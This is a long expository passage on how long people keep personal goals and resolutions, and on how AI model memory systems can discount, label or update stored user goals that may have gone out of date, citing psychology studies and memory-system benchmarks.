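The most useful figure for projects would be the share that people still hold after six months, a year or two years, with completed and abandoned projects counted separately, but none of the studies described here provides it. Two Finnish-led studies, discussed further in the section on life events, asked people repeatedly about their projects. They report which kinds of goal became more or less common, which doesn't show how long any one project lasted. For example, someone who replaced one work project with another every year would appear to have kept the same goals.

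Stability figures for life goals probably overstate how long projects last, since a person can go through several projects while pursuing one life goal. A runner who switches to swimming has dropped a project but kept the goal of staying fit. But some projects, like a ten-year plan to buy a house, may outlast an enthusiasm that would be classified as a life goal in a survey.

### How long people keep resolutions

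The evidence on resolutions is more detailed, because researchers know when the resolutions began. For *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (2020), Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues recruited 1,066 members of the Swedish public in the last week of 2016 and asked them to report their progress during 2017. Among those who replied each time, 88.8% were keeping their resolutions at the end of January, 67.8% in June, 66.2% in November and 54.7% in December.

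The fall of more than 11 points in the last month probably reflects a change in who replied, rather than many people giving up at Christmas. In most months the researchers contacted only the two groups receiving advice and encouragement, and in November fewer than half of them replied. In December they contacted everyone and 68.7% replied, so the December figure includes many people who had not been reporting and were perhaps doing less well. If everyone who didn't reply in December had also failed to keep their resolution, the true success rate would be 38%.

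An older American study gives lower numbers. Oscarsson and colleagues report that John Norcross and a co-author followed 200 people, of whom 77% had kept their resolutions after one week, 55% after one month, 43% after three months, 40% after six months and 19% after two years. More than a quarter of those still keeping their resolutions after the first week had stopped by the end of the first month, but only about 7% of those who reached the third month had stopped by the sixth. A resolution that has lasted three months is therefore much more likely to last another three than a new one is to last its first three.

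All these figures describe what people did, and people can fail to act on a goal that they still hold. The Swedish participants rated their success from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted 70% and above as success. A rating of 60% was described as "I am considering giving my New Year's resolutions a shot". People who chose it were counted as failures but had plainly not abandoned the goal. The share of people who still held their resolutions in December must therefore have been higher than the share who were keeping them, and whether a stored goal is stale depends on whether the person still holds it.

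People keep some resolutions better than others. In the Swedish study, 58.9% of people who had resolved to do something succeeded, compared with 47.1% of those who had resolved to avoid something. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) asked 2,000 Americans how much they enjoyed pursuing their resolution and how useful and important it was. People who enjoyed it more at the start of the year reported sticking to it better four months later. Importance made no significant difference. The same pattern held among Chinese adults and in the number of steps Americans walked over two weeks.

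This suggests that "I love running" is a better sign that a running goal will last than "getting fit is really important to me". However, nearly everyone rated their resolution as very important (6.27 out of 7 on average), so the importance ratings varied too little to explain much. Also, only 577 of the 2,000 participants were still answering by the end of the year.

### Leaving university and starting work

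Salmela-Aro, Aunola and Nurmi (*Personal Goals During Emerging Adulthood*, 2007) questioned 297 Finnish university students five times over ten years. The students' goals gradually shifted away from education, friends and travel and toward work, family and health.

Some of these changes in goals followed life events. The earlier students graduated and found permanent jobs, the more their education goals declined. But students with more family goals went on to marry, move in with a partner and have children earlier. Their goals changed before their circumstances did, and may have helped to change them. An assistant that updates a user's goals only after learning of a wedding could be years late.

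### Having a child

Goals can change during pregnancy as well. In *Women's and men's personal goals during the transition to parenthood* (2000), Salmela-Aro, Saisto and colleagues questioned 348 women and 277 of their partners early in the pregnancy, a month before the birth and three months after it. During the pregnancy, the women became more interested in the birth, the child's health and motherhood, and less interested in achievement-related goals. After the birth, their interest in family and health increased. First-time mothers' goals changed more than those of women who already had children, and men's goals changed less than women's.

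*Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* (Wehner, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn, 2022) compared 248 people who became parents with 294 people in relationships who had no children. Goals were highly stable, and the average importance of achievement, power, intimacy and the other goals measured changed little. Women without children cared more about achievement and variety than mothers did, but the researchers attributed this to differences in who becomes a mother.

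The two studies may both be right, because the first measured women's current projects and the second measured broad life goals. A baby can displace a project without changing the life goal behind it. A woman might stop seeking promotion in her fifth month of pregnancy and still say that a successful career matters to her as much as ever. Timing may also explain the difference. Because the later study surveyed people only twice, it could not establish when expectant parents' goals shift, as PsyPost's *mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* notes.

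A much larger German dataset supports the idea that some differences between parents and other people exist long before a birth. Buchinger's *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age* (2023) covers up to 52,052 people aged 18 to 84, who rated nine life goals in up to six surveys between 1992 and 2016. At 18, when very few had a child, people who would later become parents already cared more about a happy relationship, and less about social and political involvement, than people who would remain childless. Women who valued having children more and career success less were also more likely to become mothers, but these goals did not predict which men became fathers.

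Parenthood widened the differences between men and women. Fathers and childless women rated career success similarly for most of their lives, while mothers rated it lower until about 70. Part of that gap existed before the women had children, so motherhood does not explain all of it.

The German figures need careful interpretation. To measure priorities, Buchinger subtracted each person's average rating across all nine goals from each goal's rating, so a goal can rise on her scale merely because the others have fallen. The average participant also answered only about two of the six surveys, so her curves from ages 18 to 84 combine short stretches of many different people's lives.

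### Illness, job loss, separation and retirement

Evidence about other events is thinner. The German ratings show travel becoming more important around retirement age, presumably because people have more time, while career success becomes less important. But Buchinger plotted the ratings against people's age, not the date they stopped work, so it isn't clear whether their goals shifted before retirement, because of it or regardless of it. None of the studies described here followed people's goals through a job loss, a serious illness or a separation.

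Goals may change before a life event if the person expects it and afterwards if they don't, but the type of event is an unreliable guide to whether they expected it. In *Navigating life's twists and turns*, Radjenovic, Rupprecht and Nikitin (2025) asked 6,688 adults, most of them in Germany, about the event that had affected them most in the previous two years. The most common answers were the death of a relative or friend, the person's own illness or injury, and the birth of a child. The type of event accounted for only 30% of the variation in how much people had expected it, and the rest was variation between people who reported the same type of event.

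This study gives reason to avoid a simple rule such as "after a redundancy, review the career goals", although it did not cover goals. One person may learn of a redundancy on the day it happens, while another has spent a year planning to leave. In a separation, the partner who decides to leave has probably been revising plans for months, and an assistant might hear about it from either partner.

### How people let go of goals

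Psychologists use the term *goal disengagement* for giving up a goal. According to a theory developed by Jochen Brandtstädter and others, and summarised by Mulvihill and colleagues, people who fall short of a goal can either change their situation or behaviour to reach it, or change the goal by scaling it down, giving it lower priority or dropping it. An injured runner training for an October marathon might have physiotherapy and keep to her plan, enter the half-marathon instead, or stop racing. If she enters the half-marathon, the memory entry "run a marathon" is out of date, but deleting it would also lose the fact that she still plans to race.

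According to the theory, young adults mostly try to change their situation, while older people adjust their goals more often because they face more losses they can't reverse. *Cooperation and conflict in romantic partners' personal projects* outlines a related account, in which people aim mainly for growth in early adulthood, for keeping what they have in middle age, and for preventing or making up for losses later in life.

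Giving up a goal usually takes time. A person may spend weeks or months torn between carrying on and stopping, which researchers call an *action crisis*. Mulvihill and colleagues cite a study in which people with more intense crises later became more certain of their decision and more attracted to alternatives. During the crisis, neither "active" nor "abandoned" would accurately label the goal.

The psychologist Jutta Heckhausen and colleagues argue that people try harder as the deadline for a goal approaches, then let the goal go once the deadline has passed. If so, a burst of activity can come shortly before a goal ends, and an assistant would be wrong to treat it as a sign of lasting commitment.

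The German data fit this theory only in part. Among childless women, the importance of having children fell until about 60 but rose again after 70. Among childless men, it kept rising throughout adulthood. So people can care about something long after they have any realistic chance of getting it. Buchinger suggests that loneliness and social expectations about grandchildren may explain the late increase among women.

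Letting go of a goal can be good for people. Buchinger also found that adults who prioritized having children between ages 18 and 30 but remained childless had worse mental health and well-being in midlife. Those who came to attach less importance to having children did better. She did not study reminders, but the result suggests an assistant could do harm by repeatedly bringing up a goal the user is trying to leave behind.

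### Predicting the direction of change, or only its rate

Age and life events make the direction of some goal changes predictable. Education goals fade after graduation, family goals become more common in people's twenties and early thirties, and career success loses importance later in life. For other goals, the evidence can be used to estimate how much people will change but not in which direction. Economic goals are the clearest example. Between 18 and 40, Berkeley students' rankings relative to one another changed more on economic goals than on any other kind, yet the average fell by only 0.16 standard deviations, so nearly as many people must have moved up as down.

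An assistant can tell from the race date when Judith's marathon project will end, but not what she will want next. Health goals became more common among the Finnish students as they grew older, which is a slight reason to think Judith will stay interested in fitness after the race.

There is some evidence about how her goal of a promotion may have changed. If this is her first child, her interest in achievement may well have dropped during the pregnancy, months before her assistant could have heard about a baby. But that finding is an average for women's current projects, and the studies of life goals give little reason to think that she has stopped wanting a career. If the assistant has to guess, it has better grounds for pausing the extra work than for deleting the ambition from its memory.

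The data give a rate of change for financial goals, such as saving for a house deposit, but don't clearly show whether these goals strengthen or weaken over time. Half of the Los Angeles students who had a financial goal named one again four years later, but far more students acquired a financial goal in that time than lost one. In the German data, owning a home became steadily more important to people from the former West Germany as they aged, but became less important to people from the former East after 50.

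How fast "eat vegetarian" is likely to change depends on which level of goal it belongs to, and the assistant can't tell that from those two words. None of these studies measured vegetarianism. If Judith's diet is a moral or religious conviction, the nearest comparison is with religious goals, the most stable kind in the Berkeley data. Having a baby would then be only a weak reason to doubt the entry, since *Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth* found no average change among first-time parents in Switzerland over three years, although mothers came to differ from one another slightly more. But she saved the entry in January, so it may have been a New Year's resolution. In that case the nearest comparison is with the Swedish participants. Of those who replied in December, 55% were still keeping their resolutions.

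## Treating older entries as weaker evidence

An assistant with even a rough idea of how long goals last can trust an entry less as it gets older, without waiting for the user to mention a change. The calculation is short, but choosing its inputs and the date to count from is harder, and many published memory systems count from the wrong date.

### The half-life model

The *half-life* of a set of stored goals is the time after which half of them no longer hold. An entry's *last-confirmed date* is the latest date on which the user stated the goal or clearly acted on it. Suppose goals of some kind have a half-life of *h* months and end at a steady rate, so that half of those remaining go in every further *h* months. The chance that a goal still holds *t* months after its last-confirmed date is then

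*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Judith last mentioned her promotion in January, so in December *t* is 11. None of the studies in the previous section gives a half-life for work projects like hers. If the half-life is 12 months, *p* is 2^(−11/12), or about 0.53.

Suppose the assistant has also heard about the baby, and that users who have dropped a promotion goal are four times as likely to share such news as users who still hold one. A probability of 0.53 that the user still holds the goal means odds of about 1.13 to 1. To update the probability using Bayes' rule, the standard method for taking new evidence into account, the assistant divides these odds by four, which gives 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 0.22.

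The factor of four is a guess, and perhaps a high one, since the broad career goals of new parents barely changed in the studies described earlier. It would also count the birth twice if the 12-month half-life came from a sample of new mothers, whose babies had already shortened it. The half-life itself matters at least as much:

| Assumed half-life | Chance that the goal holds after 11 months | The same after news of the birth |
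|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 0.65 |

### When the assistant should apply the goal

Whether 0.53 is high enough depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be what the user gains if the assistant applies a goal she still holds, and *C* what she loses if it applies a stale one, both compared with leaving the goal out. On average, applying the goal gains her *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive only if

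*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

For Judith's weekly plan, suppose that help towards a promotion she still wants has a value of 4 to her, and evening courses for one she no longer wants have a value of -6. The threshold is then 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6. With a half-life of 12 months, the entry drops below 0.6 about nine months after she saved it, so by December the assistant should leave it out even if it has no record of the baby. With a half-life of more than about 15 months, it should keep the promotion in the plan until it has a record of the birth. After that, it should keep the promotion in only if the half-life is more than four years.

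Her diet entry is just as old, but the stakes are reversed, because meat could upset her far more than an unwanted vegetarian menu. With *B* at 9 and *C* at 1, the threshold is 0.1, and an entry with the same 12-month half-life would stay above it for more than three years. A single cut-off age would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two entries.

These values are illustrative. A company could try to estimate real ones from how often users correct the assistant, but corrections would undercount losses that users are slow to notice, such as Judith's missing promotion. The formula also omits the option of asking Judith, which may be better than either of the other two choices when *p* is close to the threshold.

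### Why an old entry can be the safer one

The half-life model assumes that goals end at a steady rate, which is unlikely because some are passing interests and others are lasting commitments. An assistant can't easily tell them apart on the day the user saves them. Suppose half of new entries have a half-life of three months and the rest have a half-life of ten years. After a year, 6% of the short-lived goals and 93% of the long-lived ones will remain, so a new entry has a 50% chance of lasting that long. But 94% of the remaining goals are long-lived, so a goal that has lasted a year has an 88% chance of lasting another.

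A single half-life of 12 months would match this mixture after one year, but after five years it would predict that 3% of the original entries still hold, when the true figure is 35%.

The 88% applies only if the user confirms the goal at the end of the first year. If Judith has given no sign either way since saving it, the chance that it still holds is 50%. Two entries from the same day can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and an entry from 2023 that she confirmed last month is safer to rely on than one she saved last month. The assistant should therefore measure an entry's age from its last confirmation, and its trust in the entry should fall more slowly if she has confirmed the goal repeatedly.

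In this example, the number of confirmations matters much less than the period they cover. A goal that the user confirms three months after saving it has a 64% chance of lasting another year, and one confirmed at six months has a 75% chance. Ten mentions in the first week of January would raise that chance only from 50% to 51%.

New Year's resolutions seem to follow this pattern, since people in the older American study gave up much less often after the third month than in the first. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found it in two larger collections of facts. One came from the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and the other from the simulated medical records of 1,163 patients. Karhade measured how long each fact lasted before a different one replaced it, and fitted the curve

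*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*)

where *S*(*t*) is the share of facts that survive to age *t*, and *τ* sets the timescale. If *κ* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *κ* is below 1, a fact becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted. The fitted values ran from 0.17 to 0.35 for Wikipedia and were below 1 in nine of the ten groups of medical facts. On the curve for the opening sentences of articles, about 28% survive their first year, and about 70% of those survive a second.

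Wikipedia sentences are only a rough guide to people's goals, and the simulator's rules may have produced the medical result. The one exception, chemotherapy drugs, is still useful. Their *κ* was 1.48, so the chance of a change rose with time, because courses of treatment end on a schedule. Judith's marathon goal also had a scheduled end. In September it was eight months old and would end in a few weeks.

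### Recency scores and forgetting curves

Memory software seldom calculates the probability that an entry is true. It usually gives each entry a score and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula:

score = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × recency, where recency = *e*^(−*λ*Δ*t*)

Similarity is how closely the entry matches the user's question, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The recency term is the half-life model written with different symbols, with a half-life of 0.69/*λ*. But Δ*t* is the time since the software last accessed the entry, so the recency term stays high for an entry it uses often, however old the entry is.

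*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses an early version of this rule, based on Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which describes how quickly people forget what they have memorised. An entry's retention is *R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*), where *t* is the time since it last came up and *S* is its strength. *S* starts at 1. Each time the entry comes up in conversation, *S* rises by 1 and *t* returns to zero.

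Zhong and colleagues wanted a chatbot companion that would forget in a natural way, and they called their model of forgetting exploratory and highly simplified. The model is a poor guide to whether a goal still holds because it uses Ebbinghaus's curve, which describes how people forget information. Judith's entry goes out of date because her life changes while the stored text stays the same.

The rule can also keep a stale goal in use indefinitely, because each retrieval raises the entry's retention and makes the next retrieval more likely. Suppose she asks for a plan every week from January, and the software retrieves the promotion entry each time. After 48 plans its strength is 49, and a week after the last one its retention is still 0.87, if *t* counts days. The retention of a house-deposit entry that the software never retrieved would drop to 0.001 within a week of her saving it.

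Later designs have kept the rule. The system in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) raises an entry's strength at every retrieval and deletes entries whose retention falls too low, but its tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they could not show what harm the deletions did. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a formula that counts time from the last successful retrieval. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) does better by counting confirmations separately, but it adds them to a total that also rises with every access. The remedy, simple in principle, is to let only what the user says or does restart the clock. Karhade's method does this by restarting a fact's clock when a new observation repeats the fact.

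Many of these systems also discount entries very quickly. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a half-life of about 29 days for an entry's importance, so Judith's January goals would have kept 0.03% of their weight by December. One reason may be that researchers tend to test such systems over short periods. Zhong and colleagues simulated ten days of conversation, and *FadeMem* (2026), in which entries marked as important fade more slowly, used a 30-day evaluation. Both periods were too short to show what happens to a year-old goal.

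Discounting all entries at the same rate can be worse than ignoring age. Karhade simulated five years of facts, some nearly permanent and some that changed within weeks, and ran 200 searches for the ones that were still current. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, searches that ignored age scored 0.274 and searches with a uniform rate scored 0.015, because the uniform rate pushed down permanent facts as they got older. The gap depends on the rate chosen, and a slow enough one would have done little harm. But even separate rates fitted to each kind of fact scored 0.260, slightly worse than ignoring age on this measure.

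### What age and similarity leave out

In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) proved that no formula based only on an entry's age and its similarity to the question can always rank entries correctly. They constructed two histories whose entries have the same ages and similarity scores but whose correct rankings differ.

Suppose Judith said in January that she wanted a promotion and in October that she wanted to retrain as a teacher. The second goal probably replaces the first. If she had instead said in October that she wanted to write a novel, she might well want both the novel and the promotion. If the two possible October remarks match her question equally well, the formula treats the promotion the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

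Mullick and Tüzün store the missing information, which is whether one entry replaces another. Each entry in their system has a category, a label for the question it answers (such as where the user lives), a date for any event it mentions, and a status of active, superseded, expired or retracted. Category half-lives range from 4 days for travel and other logistics to 19 days for identity, with 12 days for projects. The researchers set these half-lives by hand to balance the categories in the ranking, so they don't describe how long people keep their projects. For ten of the eleven categories, multiplying or dividing the decay rate by up to four barely changed which entries the system retrieved.

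Their system passed 76.9% of their own 516-question test, compared with 61% for Mem0, a widely used memory product. On BEAM, a test built by other researchers, it answered 46.8% of questions correctly, compared with 32.9% for Mem0. When they removed the categories and kept the same kind of records in a simpler, uniform way for every entry, accuracy on their own test hardly changed, but the share of answers containing invented details rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come more from recording what has replaced or ended an entry than from giving each kind of entry its own rate of decay.

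They also measured how much harm stale entries do once retrieved. The pass rate was 75.8% when all the retrieved entries were current and 6.0% when some were stale. Stale entries evidently do more than add clutter, though they should do less harm in everyday use, because the questions were designed to catch the mistake of relying on outdated information.

### HabitusMem's records

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, start from a more general version of the calculation about Judith. They treat what the user currently wants as a hidden state *z*, and the assistant's belief about it as a probability *b*. After each new interaction *o*, the belief becomes

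*b*ₜ(*z*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) ∫ *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*ₜ₋₁) d*z*ₜ₋₁

The integral carries the previous belief forward while allowing for the chance that the user has changed, and the factor in front adjusts the result for the new evidence. With one goal and two states, held and dropped, the integral corresponds to 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the factor in front corresponds to dividing the odds by four. Unlike the half-life model, the formula can also include the chance that a user returns to a goal she dropped, as some of the Berkeley graduates apparently did.

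Lu and colleagues never calculate this formula, but they use it to justify what a memory entry should contain. They trained a language model to write entries with four fields. The *claim* is the preference or fact. The *evidence* lists the messages that support it, which distinguishes a habit confirmed many times from a guess based on one purchase. The *scope* gives when the claim applies, for example "this delivery only". The *status* records whether it is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. Entries have no date field, but software could look up the last-confirmed date from the messages cited as evidence.

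In one example, a woman asks an assistant to buy dog food without naming a brand. The entries give the brand, the size, the current flavour and an alternative flavour she had already put in her basket. The current flavour is out of stock, so the assistant orders the alternative.

An assistant based on the Qwen3.5 model answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences change. It got 53.7% right with HabitusMem's entries and 48.9% with the best rival memory system. With the user's whole history it got 56.9% right, but it had to read about 60 times as much text. In a separate test with 771 errands, such as deliveries and travel bookings, the assistant using HabitusMem completed 13.1% of them in all four attempts, about the same as with the full history.

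Only a small part of this gain came from the evidence, scope and status fields. Lu and colleagues trained another version that wrote the same claims as plain sentences, and it scored 1.3 points lower with Qwen and 1.9 points lower with a second model, DeepSeek. Choosing entries to suit the question mattered far more. When the memory writer was not given the question, accuracy with Qwen fell from 53.7% to about 40%.

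### How often interests fade

Anyone designing a method that discounts old entries needs to know how many of them no longer apply. For *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark from Meta and the University of Pennsylvania, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of social-media use. They found that 77% were reinforced by later activity, 13% were fading, 8% were emerging and 1% were short bursts.

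Steady interests outnumber fading ones by about six to one, which gives some support for a light discount, but the records cover only 30 days. It would be wrong to convert 13% a month into a five-month half-life, because a fading interest hasn't necessarily ended, and an interest that lasts 30 days may be gone in a year. The figures also leave out interests too brief to count as sustained, and they describe what people looked at, not what they were trying to achieve.

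To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each artificial user's records from the pooled activity of about ten real people with similar interests. This probably makes interests look steadier than they are. If one of the ten loses interest in fishing while another takes it up, for example, the artificial user appears to like fishing throughout.

The same benchmark includes questions asked after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, has ended. When GPT-5.5 used Mem0, which retrieves individual facts, 51.4% of answers still relied on the outdated interest. When it instead used a single profile that it rewrote as new activity came in, the figure was 25.7%. The accuracy scores in Jiang and colleagues' text and chart differ by up to four points for some systems, but the order of these two is the same in both. Rewriting the profile gives the software a chance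 to remove a finished interest, whereas a search for relevant facts can keep finding it.

Other results show that an assistant loses useful information if it discards old records altogether. Jiang and colleagues found that systems did worst on questions whose earliest supporting evidence was of middling age, and better when it was very recent or very old. The oldest preferences were probably easier because users had kept repeating them. Lu and colleagues' system normally reads the beginning of a user's history when the whole history doesn't fit. When they gave most of the available space to the latest messages instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by about three points. Part of the fall may be because they had trained the system on the beginnings of histories.

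Old entries can also help to interpret new ones. If Judith has gone back to running three times since 2020, an autumn without running is probably weaker evidence that she has quit than it would be for someone who took it up last spring. Software that keeps only the past six months of entries can't distinguish the two cases. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) describes a profile that uses dated evidence this way, giving more weight to long-held habits than to one-off remarks.

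### Allergies and other dangerous omissions

"User is allergic to nuts" may be the most important entry in an assistant's memory, even though the user may mention it only once. The threshold formula handles such entries correctly if it includes the stakes. If ignoring a real allergy would be 1,000 times worse than needlessly avoiding nuts, the threshold is about 0.001, so the assistant should respect the entry until it is 99.9% sure that the allergy is gone.

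Recency scores don't account for how serious it would be to overlook an entry. When Judith asks for a birthday menu, a year-old allergy entry could rank below last week's remark about liking Thai food. Karhade gives the medical parallel of a cancer patient whose record contains a genetic mutation and a scan. The mutation was noted once in 2021 and is still key to choosing treatment in 2025, while the scan is from 2023 and no longer reflects the disease. A uniform discount for age penalises the mutation more than the scan.

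Entries about allergies, medicines and legal restrictions should therefore keep their full weight however old they are, and the assistant should see them whenever they could matter, though it may still fail to use them. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant entries, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant ones, so a model that does the first well won't necessarily remember a nut allergy.

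Deleting an entry is more dangerous than giving it a low score, because software can't recover an entry it has erased. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a discounted record is still stored and that the right question can still retrieve it. This is a useful safeguard for an allergy but a defect when the user has asked the assistant to forget something, in which case the entry should be deleted rather than discounted.

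### Goals that people seldom mention

Months without a mention can be evidence for or against a goal still being current, depending on how often people talk about goals of that kind. The half-life model leaves this out and lowers *p* only for the time that has passed.

Suppose a user who is still vegetarian has a 30% chance of mentioning her diet over 11 months, while one who has given it up has a 50% chance of mentioning that, perhaps by asking how to cook a steak. Silence is then more likely from the vegetarian (70%) than from the former vegetarian (50%), so it raises the chance that the entry is still true from 0.53 to 0.61. Silence about a promotion can have the opposite effect. If 80% of people who still wanted one would have mentioned it by now, and only 20% of those who had lost interest would have said so, silence lowers the chance from 0.53 to 0.22, as large a drop as the news of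 the birth produced.

These percentages are also invented, but a company could estimate real ones from its own conversations. Until it does, it would be safer to treat silence as evidence that a goal is out of date only if the goal needs regular help, such as training for a race, and not if it is a settled habit like a diet.

### Dates and labels that the model ignores

A low score makes a difference only if software uses it to decide what the model reads. In the simplest design, the model reads every entry without its score. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) describes storing facts in a small set of additional model weights, parts of which can decay at different rates. Assistants that store text have to either leave an entry out or tell the model how old it is.

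*PreCoMem* (2026) includes an example of the second approach, a prompt that gives a date and time for each remembered message and tells the model to prefer the most recent one if two conflict. This could help when Judith has mentioned both a promotion and a move into teaching, but not if she lost interest in the promotion without saying so, because there is no newer message to prefer. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the facts Mem0 stored also had dates, yet about half of the answers still relied on expired interests.

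Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether models follow the labels on an entry. For each of ten topics, they wrote short histories in which a preference was active, superseded or retracted, then checked both the resulting entry and the answer. Their system correctly labelled the preference in all ten retracted cases, but Qwen answered only one of them correctly and DeepSeek two. Each model answered nine of the ten superseded cases correctly. A retracted entry only marks what to avoid, without the replacement that a superseded entry gives the model to use. Ten cases are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

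It would therefore be unwise to give a model a stale goal and rely on an attached warning. Mullick and Tüzün's software removes entries whose status doesn't suit the question before the model sees them, but still lets the model use superseded entries when the user asks about the past. Removal can also make it harder for a model to avoid an old preference. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to forget her love of modernist architecture and later wants ideas for renovating her house. Three of the four possible answers bring the old preference back in different words, and the assistant rejects them because it can recognize the preference from the retracted entry.

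## Noticing from later conversation that a goal has changed

A label such as "superseded" helps only if the assistant learns that something has replaced the entry. Sometimes the user says so. More often, the user reveals the change in a request about something else, and the assistant has to work out how it affects existing entries. For example, Judith's assistant might first learn of the baby when she asks how long newborns sleep.

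### Two types of implicit conflict

The most direct tests of this ability are in *STALE*, which Chao and colleagues published in May 2026. Their formal definition of an implicit conflict sets two conditions. Together with general knowledge, the later remark must make something the assistant believed about the user false, and nobody must have pointed this out with words like "I no longer" or "actually, I now". In symbols, the first condition is

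*K*, *m*ₙ ⊨ ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

where *K* is general knowledge, *m*ₙ is the new remark, *v*ₒ(*a*) is the old value of some attribute *a*, such as the user's home city, and ⊨ means "implies".

In a *same-attribute conflict*, the earlier and later remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who said she lives in Seattle mentions her new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated conflict*, a later remark about one attribute makes an earlier remark about another untrue. For example, if a user who cycles to work says she has broken her leg, the remark is about her health, but it also implies that she isn't cycling to work. That inference depends on knowing that people with broken legs don't cycle, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

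The formula requires implication, but few remarks about a person's life are that conclusive. The Portland apartment, for example, could be for a daughter at college. In another of the paper's examples, a user who had settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. This is meant to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well.

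### Three ways to ask

Chao and colleagues produced 400 scenarios. For each, a language model wrote an early remark and a later one that implicitly undermined it. A second model rejected pairs in which the conflict was too obvious or wasn't real, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers turned each remark into a conversation and placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to about 150,000 tokens.

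Each scenario comes with three questions. A *direct question* asks whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. A *loaded question* takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. An *ordinary request*, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?", mentions neither the cycling nor the leg, so the assistant has to account for the change unprompted. Judith's request for a weekly plan is an ordinary request.

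The table gives the percentage of correct answers in May 2026, with same-attribute conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it.

| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
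| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM, using GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models without a separate memory program. It usually identified outdated facts when asked directly, but it answered most questions that assumed an old fact as if that fact were still true. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of outdated facts in same-attribute conflicts but took the change into account in only 39% of ordinary requests. Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system.

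The results on loaded questions matter less for goals than for facts. *STALE* always expects the assistant to correct the user. People can forget that a broken leg rules out cycling, but they are seldom mistaken about whether they are seeking a promotion. If Judith writes in December, "Since I'm going for promotion, what should I put in my appraisal?", her question is the latest evidence of what she wants, and the assistant should treat it as confirmation.

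### How the newer remark gets ignored

LightMem is a program that stores and retrieves memories for a language model. When a new remark arrived, it looked up the three most closely related entries. The outdated entry was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. It therefore revised the outdated entry in about 2% of all cases and otherwise kept both the old and new versions.

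When LightMem searched its store to answer a direct question, it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2%. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of its answers in those cases were wrong, so better search alone would not have fixed most of the errors on ordinary requests.

Models that read the whole history have a related problem. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in two Qwen models. Attention between the old conversation and the new one was weak, which suggests that the models did not reconcile the two before the question arrived. Attention to the new conversation tended to be higher when the models answered ordinary requests correctly. This is a correlation in small samples, so it doesn't establish what caused the errors.

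An assistant that keeps only short notes can lose the update altogether. In mid-2026 results on LongMemEval, an older memory test, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of questions about changed facts with the full conversation and 77% with notes it maintained itself. In a smaller test with 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation became 24 times longer, and allowing proportionally longer notes didn't help. Training can recover some of the loss. In a single training run, rewarding a small model for using current facts and penalising it for using outdated ones raised its accuracy from 9.0% to 16.7%.

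### CUPMEM

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, determines how new information affects old entries when it arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it. It files each entry under an area of life and a narrower slot within that area, then works in four steps.

1. After a new conversation, it extracts the statements that might change the user's situation, such as "I broke my leg".
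2. It collects the old entries to check. These are the entries in the same slot, those in slots the news could affect (for a broken leg, commuting and exercise), and a limited number from the rest of the store.
3. A language model gives each of these entries one of four verdicts: keep, stale, replace or unknown.
4. When the user next asks something, the answering model relies on active entries and treats stale ones as history. If the verdict was "unknown", CUPMEM stops the model from assuming that the old value still holds.

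With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Much of the gain came from loaded questions, because CUPMEM blocks assumptions it has already marked as out of date. On ordinary requests, it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran without CUPMEM.

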